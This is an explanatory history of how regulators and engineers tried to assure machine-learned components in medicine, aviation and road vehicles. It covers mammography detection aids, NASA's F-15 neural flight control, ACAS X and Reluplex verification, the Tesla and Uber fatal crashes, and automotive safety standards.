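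A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published the earlier study in 2007. It covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during the study, so the team could compare their results before and after the change.

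Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, comparing 495,818 that radiologists read with an aid and 129,807 that they read without one. The study included 271 radiologists and 3,159 cancers.

| | Fenton's team: before | Fenton's team: after | Lehman and colleagues: without aid | Lehman and colleagues: with aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
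| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Fenton's team found a clear increase in false alarms with ImageChecker. Biopsies rose by about 20%, and the team estimated that finding one more cancer meant recalling 157 more women, about eight times the number calculated from Freer and Ulissey's figures. Only 156 women screened with ImageChecker had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, and the study could not rule out the improvement to 88% that the FDA had announced.

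The study by Lehman and colleagues was large enough to rule out a gain of that size. At the favourable end of their 95% confidence interval, the aid would have raised sensitivity by only about one percentage point. They did not find the extra false alarms that Fenton's team had found, so the two studies disagree about the harm, but neither showed a clear benefit.

Their most worrying result is that the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without an aid found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution, because this was a subgroup and radiologists might have used the aid on harder cases. But the aid could plausibly have caused the difference, because in an earlier experiment radiologists were less likely to flag some kinds of visible lesion when the software had not marked them. Krieger had feared something similar for Pap smears.

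An aid can do well in its approval study and still be of no use in a clinic, partly because the two settings differ. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 17 of 19 radiologists found more cancers with the software, and all 19 recalled more women. But 31 of the 120 test cases were cancers, about one in four, compared with about one in 200 in the data from Lehman and colleagues. They calculated that even if an aid worked as well as its strongest supporters believed, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. A radiologist who dismisses that many is likely to dismiss some correct marks as well.

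This problem did not show up in the FDA's incident reports, because a device that fails to help causes no incident to report. When the agency proposed looser controls for these aids in the Federal Register (2018), it counted three recalls and one adverse-event report for the whole class, and took this as evidence that the aids were about as safe as similar products under lighter regulation.

### How defenders of the aids replied

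Some critics replied that Fenton's team had studied the technology too early. Its data came from film mammograms, an early version of the software and radiologists who were still learning to use it. Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the results disappointing but pointed out that proving the value of mammography itself had taken two or three decades of controversy, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. The timing defence was reasonable in 2007 but much weaker by 2015, because Lehman and colleagues used digital mammograms and got the same result when they left out each radiologist's first year with computer-aided detection.

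*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial of 31,057 women, gave defenders of the aids better evidence. One reader with an aid performed about as well as two readers without one (Yee, *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*). This is a strong argument for the aids in a screening programme that pays two people to read every mammogram. It is weaker evidence for the United States, where only about 5% of practices used a second reader in the mid-1990s. American clinics needed to know whether one radiologist did better with the aid than without it, which the trial did not test.

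The aids did seem to find more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Lehman and colleagues found 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms with an aid and 0.9 without. This could count as earlier detection, but these cancers usually progress slowly, and neither study measured whether finding them saved lives.

Others defended the idea of these aids more than the existing products. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that the aids would become increasingly important if designers addressed some neglected problems. The current federal rule, as reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, allows such aids if manufacturers show that they improve readers' performance in the intended population. Manufacturers may still use a reader study to show this, but the earlier aids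 had also done well in reader studies.

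## 1998 to 2017: flight tests, safety arguments and formal proof

Clinical trials were enough for the FDA, but no trial could confirm the very low failure rates that aviation requires of critical systems. Engineers who wanted to use neural networks in aircraft therefore had to find other evidence. Over about two decades, they developed ways to limit the effects of a network's errors and, for small networks, to prove what the network would do.

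### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in a programme called the Intelligent Flight Control System. They wanted a control system that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable, and NASA also had airliners in mind, according to FlightGlobal.

A flight controller needs numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly it pitches when its angle to the airflow changes. Engineers normally keep these numbers in large tables. The team trained the first network to reproduce them using much less memory, then froze it. NASA's *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes how the network first ran passively while instruments recorded its output, and then supplied the numbers to an experimental controller. The pilot could quickly switch back to conventional control. These flights ended in April 1999.

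NASA reported the best grade of handling among its results, but the flights also showed degraded handling in pitch. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, explains that this happened because the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until the flights were over. The team could have made the same mistake in a data table, so the problem had more to do with controlling data than with neural networks.

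When the programme resumed in 2001, the team kept the faulty network to see whether a second network that learned in flight could correct it. In the summer of 2003, an algorithm estimated the aircraft's true responses during flight, and the second network learned the differences between those estimates and the first network's figures. Its output went to recorders and the control room but not to the controls. One of the pitch values estimated in flight differed from the first network's figure by more than half. Adding the corrections to a simulator improved the predicted handling from the second-best grade to the best.

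In a later version, learning networks did affect the controls. They adjusted their weights 80 times a second to reduce the gap between the aircraft's response and the one the pilot had asked for. To test them, the team froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10.

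Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Pitch response generally improved, and in one case the networks cut unwanted rolling by about 30%. But the pilots' ratings showed no consistent improvement, partly because the pilots had learned to cope with the frozen surface on their own. In two of one pilot's three tests, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as he tried to correct it, and he rated that part of the handling 7. The engineers traced the problem to one weight in the pitch network. A weight in the roll network could have compensated, but the team had set the networks to ignore small errors, and the rocking was too small to trigger learning.

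The learning networks did better in a test that made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports larger stability margins with them than without. However, the networks' weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring.

### How NASA protected the aircraft

The learning networks ran on a single research processor with no backup, so the team planned for that processor to fail. The worst case was a "hardover", in which a faulty command drives a control surface rapidly in one direction and holds it there. The fourfold-redundant main flight-control computers returned the aircraft to conventional control if its acceleration, altitude or other measurements left a set range.

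In simulation, the monitor did not provide enough protection. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a pitch hardover in which the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped. The pilots had asked that switching the network off never jolt them by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

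The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which put a window around the network's commands. Inside the window, commands could change as fast as the control surfaces could follow. The window drifted slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge. The flight-control computer then limited the command, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the computer switched the network off. With the limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

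Larson and colleagues tested the limiter in simulation by inserting a hardover at a different half-second of the manoeuvre in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They generally flew only the conditions in which the simulated loads stayed within 80% of the airframe's design limit. In a few cases the limiter was too sensitive and switched the network off almost as soon as it engaged.

The F-15 work gave engineers a working example of a safety argument that did not depend on the network's output being correct. It was not certification, because the F-15 was a research aircraft flown by test pilots.

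### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

In 2003, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York set out what such an argument would have to cover. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* sketches the top of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main goal, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe for its function. Four goals support it, and the altitude callout example from the first section shows what each would mean in practice.

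| Goal | What the developer must show | Example for the altitude callout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G2 | The network performs the intended function, or a safe part of it | It plays the recording when the aircraft descends through 500 feet |
| G3 | Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even as it learns | Training on new flights does not spoil its response to old ones |
| G4 | It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning any outside the specified set | It rejects a height that jumps from 900 feet to 40,000 |
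| G5 | It produces no hazardous outputs | It never says "five hundred" at 200 feet |

G2 was the hardest to meet. Kurd and Kelly did not think that trying inputs and observing outputs was enough. They wanted developers to analyse the neurons and weights and explain what function the network computed, but they recognised that an ordinary network's behaviour is spread across its weights in a way people cannot understand. So they suggested building networks from smaller modules with identifiable functions. G5 was easier, because a separate monitor or a fixed limit on the output could enforce it, much like NASA's limiter. They considered G4 optional, depending on the application.

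Kurd and Kelly based their criteria on product evidence, whereas conventional software relied mostly on process evidence. A team can follow a careful training procedure and still not know what function the network has learned. Product evidence includes analysis of the finished network as well as test scores. Kurd and Kelly still saw some use for process evidence, for example in reducing implementation mistakes.

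As one possible compromise between performance and safety, they also proposed that a network could learn during development but not in use. A developer could then analyse the network once, because no later learning would invalidate the analysis. This gives up the main attraction of a system like NASA's, which was meant to adapt to unforeseen damage.

The F-15 flights suggest that the compromise was worth making. The three settings of the frozen stabilator should have had nearly the same effect on handling, but one pilot had the rocking problem in only two of them, because the network's weights had settled differently. To investigate, the engineers recorded the weights at the end of each test and held them constant in a model, since they could analyse the learning network only by freezing it.

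Kurd and Kelly's criteria listed things to prove, but there were few methods for proving them. Engineers developed the runtime monitor into a general design to address G5, but had to wait for formal verification to address G2.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler, conventionally assured component that checks a learned component in use and can override it. The usual design works like this:

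1. The learned component reads its sensors and proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the action, or the state of the aircraft, is within limits that engineers have shown to be safe.
3. If it is, a switch passes the action on.
4. If it is not, the switch hands control to a simpler backup, which keeps the aircraft safe but may do the job less well.

Developers apply the full conventional process of requirements, traceability and coverage to the monitor, the switch and the backup. The learned component can then have a lower assurance level or none. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding design to stop them from affecting safety.

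The standards body ASTM International turned this into guidance for drones in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269, 2017). The standard gives applicants a way to show an aviation authority that the design constrains a drone's "complex functions". The next edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), dropped "unmanned" from the title and offers assurance at run time as "an alternative to design-time assurance". Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing employees, explained the thinking behind a revision of the standard. The FAA employees' involvement shows some interest inside the agency, but does not mean the agency has accepted the method.

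A monitor greatly reduces what a developer must prove about the network. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one such error in 10,000. Dangerous errors then get past the monitor about once in 10 million hours. A developer can measure the network's error rate by testing, but the monitor's miss rate is harder to measure because it depends on which errors the network makes, and the monitor may be worst at catching those nobody imagined.

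The monitor must also act early enough for the backup to recover, as the 10.5 g simulation showed. If it acts too early, it keeps switching off a component that is working properly.

The main weakness is that some functions have no simple checker. NASA's engineers could write down what a hardover looked like, and they had a conventional control system to fall back on. It is harder to check whether a network has found the runway in a camera image, because a short program that could do so reliably would make the network almost unnecessary. Engineers can still check indirectly, for example by comparing the network's answer with satellite navigation, but then the safe function is only as good as the navigation. Schweiger and colleagues report that the method works where a traditional algorithm exists for the problem and can reliably judge the learned component, and that not every application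 will have such an algorithm.

### ACAS X, a computer-optimised table

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote its rules by hand and tuned them over many years, whereas a computer generates the logic for its replacement, ACAS X.

Its designers describe an encounter by a few variables, such as the aircraft's relative height and rates of climb. They set a cost for each undesirable outcome, with a very high cost for a near-collision and a low one for an unnecessary alert. They also build a model of how likely each situation is to lead to each other situation, given the advice to the pilot. A computer then finds the cheapest action *a* for every situation *s*:

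J(s) = minₐ [ C(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) J(s′) ]

Here C is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and J is the expected total cost from a situation onwards. The computer calculates J by dynamic programming. It works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, so each step uses later values of J that it has already calculated.

As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose an alert carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 10,000. If the chance of collision is 1 in 1,000 when the system stays silent and 1 in 50,000 when it tells the pilot to climb, the expected penalty is 10 for silence and 1.2 for the alert, so the system should issue the alert. If the chances are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.01, so the system should stay silent.

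The computer stores the scores in a table. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that engineers load this table into the aircraft's equipment before flight. According to FAA briefing slides, people used to revise the rules by hand, but for ACAS X they define the measures of performance and computers generate the table.

RTCA published the performance standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018, alongside EUROCAE's European counterpart, *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018). The FAA's technical standard order took effect on 28 February 2020. In an FAA briefing, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) describes the advance as "optimized resolution logic" in place of rules. The FAA classes wrong or missing advice as hazardous and requires Level B software. It allows higher failure probabilities than usual for that level, because pilots also look out of the window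 and controllers keep aircraft apart.

A fixed table was probably easier to approve than a network, partly because it has the same locality as the engine tables described earlier. The program that reads it is ordinary code, which developers can trace to requirements. The table also has a finite number of entries, so a computer can check every one. Researchers had applied formal methods to the table to find regions where collisions could not occur.

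Nobody wrote down a reason for each number in the table, but the numbers follow from the costs and the probability model, which people can review. The FAA therefore accepted safety-critical logic that no engineer had written as rules, though a computer had calculated it from a stated model rather than fitting it to examples.

### Does certified ACAS X contain a neural network?

The FAA's material on ACAS X describes a table and optimised logic, with no mention of a neural network. The primary documents do not support the common claim, made in Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, that onboard versions compress the table with deep neural networks and that the system has been operating on commercial aircraft "for years". The networks come from research, mostly on ACAS Xu, the version for drones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still describes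 the open-source networks in this field as proofs of concept.

The claim about years of service also looks exaggerated. In September 2023, Maggard reported that the FAA had neither granted any certification under its order nor received an application for one, and that European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa. Bianco dates European approval to March 2025.

RTCA does, however, allow a manufacturer to use a different implementation if it shows equivalent performance and compatibility with other aircraft's systems. A company could therefore propose a network, but it would have to show that the network was as good as the table. Researchers had been working on this problem for the drone version.

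### Compressing the drone version

ACAS Xu advises a drone to turn, so its table needs more variables than a table that covers only climbing and descending. Even after heavy reduction, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and its designers worried that certified equipment might not have enough memory. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

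*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these prototypes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It has 300 neurons in six hidden layers, and its five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

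The networks varied smoothly between the table's entries, so they sometimes performed better than the table, but nobody could check them by going through a list. Earlier testing of the collision-avoidance system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for the networks, because they could behave badly in a region between the tested points.

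### How Reluplex proves a property

Reluplex searches a chosen range of inputs for one that breaks a stated rule. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the rule for every input in that range, including those nobody tested.

The callout network is small enough to illustrate the method. To prove that it stays silent in a climb, its developers would search for a counterexample, which would be ten steadily rising height readings that make the recording play. With a standard squashing function, the final value exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total before squashing is above zero, so the search involves only linear equations and inequalities, except at the eight neurons that replace negative totals with zero.

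Reluplex gives each of these neurons two variables, one for its value before the replacement and one for its value after. It first allows the two to be inconsistent and uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, to find values that satisfy all the other constraints. It then looks for a neuron whose two variables are inconsistent, such as −2 before and 3 after, and corrects it. The correction may violate another constraint, so Reluplex repeats the process. If it has to correct the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. If every case is impossible, the rule holds. Otherwise the program produces a set of height readings that makes the network call out in a climb.

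A computer could try all 256 on-off combinations of the callout network, but the drone networks, with 300 neurons, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex was practical because it could ignore most of the splits. The researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons into separate on and off cases settled all the others. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all of them, seven in under ten seconds, while the best of five existing tools answered three.

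They then tested ten more demanding rules.

| Rule | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear of conflict" scores well enough when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two rules) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
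| It advises a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| It never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time | Not given |
| After a weak left turn with large vertical separation, it advises the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three other rules about consistent advice | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours |

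For the false rule about weak left turns, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also shown the disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures occurred because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice, which the team later decided was acceptable. The rule they broke was therefore wrong, and a proof that they followed it would have been of little use.

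These proofs gave Kurd and Kelly's G2 the kind of analytical evidence it had lacked, but they had limits. The general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Reluplex's results were not strictly guaranteed, because it used ordinary computer arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. It could prove that a small change to a particular input would not alter the advice, but it could prove this for all inputs only on small networks. And a proof that a network gives the intended advice does not show that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision. Later researchers proved that the aircraft would avoid collisions in simplified versions of the system by calculating every position it could reach.

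### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers had faster methods than Reluplex. But Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete (able to settle every question) and practical for large networks. Other researchers have tried to extend Reluplex to image processing. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

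Christensen and colleagues avoid the need for a perfect network by running their network on every entry of the original table and storing the correct advice wherever it gets the answer wrong. In use, the system checks this list of exceptions first and runs the network only if the list has no matching entry. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each and reproduced at least 97% of the table. Together with their exceptions, they were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for a simplified horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for a vertical one.

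The combination is correct at every point in the table, but the exhaustive check does not cover the values in between. An earlier version covered them by dividing the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes and checking each one with formal tools. To keep that manageable, its developers fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only one value of the time until loss of vertical separation.

Collision avoidance is also an unusually favourable case, because the table contains the right advice for every entry and so serves as the specification. A network that detects runways has no such table. Its developers can prove that small changes in brightness do not alter its output for a particular image, but they cannot write a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels are runways. Schweiger and colleagues are therefore optimistic about formal proof only for networks of limited complexity that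 have restricted inputs and outputs and requirements engineers can express mathematically. The final report of a research project on airborne machine learning, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), likewise calls for significant advances in assurance and new standards specific to AI.

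## 2016 to 2026: road vehicles, from fatal crashes to approval of automated driving

While aviation researchers were still proving properties of small collision-avoidance networks, carmakers were selling cars that used machine-learned components to find lanes and vehicles in camera images. Nobody had approved those components separately, because no rule required it.

American makers certify their own cars, and no federal standard covered automated driving. Uber, for example, fitted its own automated driving system to Volvo SUVs for testing on public roads, and switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever that system was driving. Neither change broke a federal standard, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents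 and recommends changes but cannot make rules.

European authorities approved cars before sale, mostly by testing their functions. An inspector could check that a car held its lane at a given speed without asking whether engineers had written the lane-finding software or trained it. UN rules on steering required carmakers to explain the safety concept behind complex electronics, but not to justify their training data.

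Carmakers also had a voluntary safety standard, ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011. It assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. A carmaker can therefore claim a lower level if an attentive driver would step in, but the drivers in two fatal crashes did not.

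### The 2016 Tesla crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, killing its driver. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but neither the car nor its driver braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

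Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the scale of the engineering society SAE, so it steered and controlled speed, but the driver had to watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives by itself but can signal a person to take over. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its operational design domain.

The Tesla recorded no sign of having detected the lorry. The NTSB traced this to the design of the emergency braking, which Tesla had built to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, tested a Tesla and a Mercedes, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. None of the manufacturers it asked had designed their braking systems for that case up to the 2016 model year.

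A second design failure was that drivers could switch on Autopilot outside limited-access roads, which have no cross traffic. Tesla's manual recommended it only for those roads, but the driver was able to use it on the road where he died.

Supervision also failed. The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it detected his hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active.

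The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable causes, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver go so long without paying attention.

NHTSA (2017) closed its own investigation, which covered 43,781 cars, without finding a defect. The systems had performed as designed, and NHTSA did not treat their inability to handle cross traffic as a defect.

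### The 2018 Uber death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car's automated driving system to reach Level 4, but it was still under development, so an employee sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. The NTSB reconstructed how the system had classified her during that time.

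| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
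| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classifier was probably learned, and learned classifiers sometimes switch between labels for the same object. Uber's design made this much more dangerous, because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

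The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had designed in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The system did not alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within set limits on braking. It could not avoid the collision within those limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

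Those limits would have let the car stop in time if the system had predicted her path earlier. They allowed a car at 45 mph to stop in about 140 feet, and the car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact.

Volvo later simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The model assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably optimistic. Uber had switched the Volvo system off partly because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and because the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources.

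The operator was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown such behaviour. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

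The NTSB also criticised NHTSA, which invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

### Which parts of ISO 26262 suit machine learning

Between the two crashes, three researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada checked how far the existing standard could cover learned components. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in its software part. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units, and sorted the 34 techniques into three groups:

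- **Usable as they stand.** Most of these treat the component as a black box, such as tests at the boundaries of its input range. Some look inside, such as fault injection, which for a network could mean breaking connections or changing weights at random.
- **Usable after adaptation.** In a walk-through, for example, reviewers follow the code step by step, which they cannot do directly with a network's weights.
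- **Not applicable.** About 40% of the techniques, or roughly 14, make sense only for code. One is a rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose.

Much of the standard therefore applied to machine learning, but the suitable techniques it highly recommended were mostly for the lower ASILs. Salay and colleagues proposed replacing detailed rules with their intent. For example, the rule on variable names exists to make software easier to understand, so the standard could ask for accepted ways of increasing clarity and leave the choice to the developer.

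More fundamentally, Salay and colleagues argued that ISO 26262 requires engineers to specify fully what a component should do, and nobody can do that for recognising a pedestrian. Aviation engineers had treated this problem as a reason to exclude neural networks. Salay and colleagues concluded instead that machine learning may be the only way to build a function when people cannot write the rule for it, so the standard should relax this requirement. Developers could still write partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

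They did not think better training data alone could make errors rare enough at high ASILs. They recommended safeguards such as training separate recognisers on different data, so that disagreement between them could reveal an error, or limiting the network to actions already known to be safe.

They also advised against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no stable parts for an assessor to examine, because retraining can change its internal structure arbitrarily. In 2024, Tesla began releasing a version of its driving software that it described as end-to-end.

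A follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), assessed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and proposed additions where it found gaps. The standard's second edition, published that December, still had no requirements specific to machine learning.

### How many test miles would be enough

If engineers could not rely on the development process to show that a car was safe, they might hope to show it by driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the same statistics that limit testing in aviation, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at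 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is better, if it is truly 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

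The first row is a minimum, and even a very safe fleet could fail to meet it. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only about a 55% chance of having none.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) disputed the mathematics because RAND and two companies had used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance. It matters more for a fleet much safer than human drivers, which would have very few deaths.

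The other two columns are more encouraging. Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by 2015, but a commercial fleet could collect enough data on injuries within a few years. The public would already be using the fleet during that time. Kalra and Paddock accepted this, and recommended pilot programmes, simulation, and regulations that authorities revise as evidence arrives.

### Standards for harm without a fault

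ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. The Florida Tesla had not malfunctioned, and much of what went wrong in Tempe resulted from the way Uber had designed the system. ISO addressed this gap in ISO 21448, published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which means preventing harm that a system's limitations or foreseeable misuse can cause even when nothing has broken.

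Developers who use the standard classify driving situations as safe or hazardous, and as known or unknown. They look for conditions that trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and then improve the system or restrict where it can operate. They also search for unknown hazardous situations, for example by driving varied routes. Failing to detect a pedestrian therefore counts as a limitation to find and reduce, even if every line of code is correct. Developers find it difficult to know when to stop searching, because nobody can count the unknown situations that remain.

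The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard requires developers of vehicles that drive without human supervision to produce a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including how the developer collected and labelled training data, but sets no pass mark for performance. Developers must also keep checking their claims after release. If a safety case relies on the perception system rarely losing track of pedestrians, for example, the company should measure how often this happens on the road.

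Neither standard explains in much detail how to develop a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more detail. It extends both standards to components that use artificial intelligence, and covers their safety requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring in use. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

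A method from the University of York called AMLAS shows what an argument about a learned component contains. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe its six stages, which run from setting the component's safety requirements to testing it inside the finished system. At the data stage, the developer must justify four properties. For a pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

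| Property | What the developer would have to show |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | The training images come from the same type of camera as the car's |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct, including for people who are partly hidden |
| Balance | The data contain enough images of less common cases, such as wheelchair users |
| Completeness | The images cover the whole operational design domain, including night and rain |

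This replaces some of the line-by-line evidence that a network cannot provide. But the developer still has to decide how many night-time images are enough, and an assessor has to judge whether that decision was reasonable.

All of these standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

### The first international approval

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, was the first international rule that let authorities approve a Level 3 car. It covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing lanes. Two years later, countries agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h and allow lane changes.

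The regulation defines some of the required performance by formula. When another vehicle cuts in at a lower speed, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. If the car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, it must avoid any collision that is more than about 1.2 seconds away. Closer cut-ins may be impossible to avoid.

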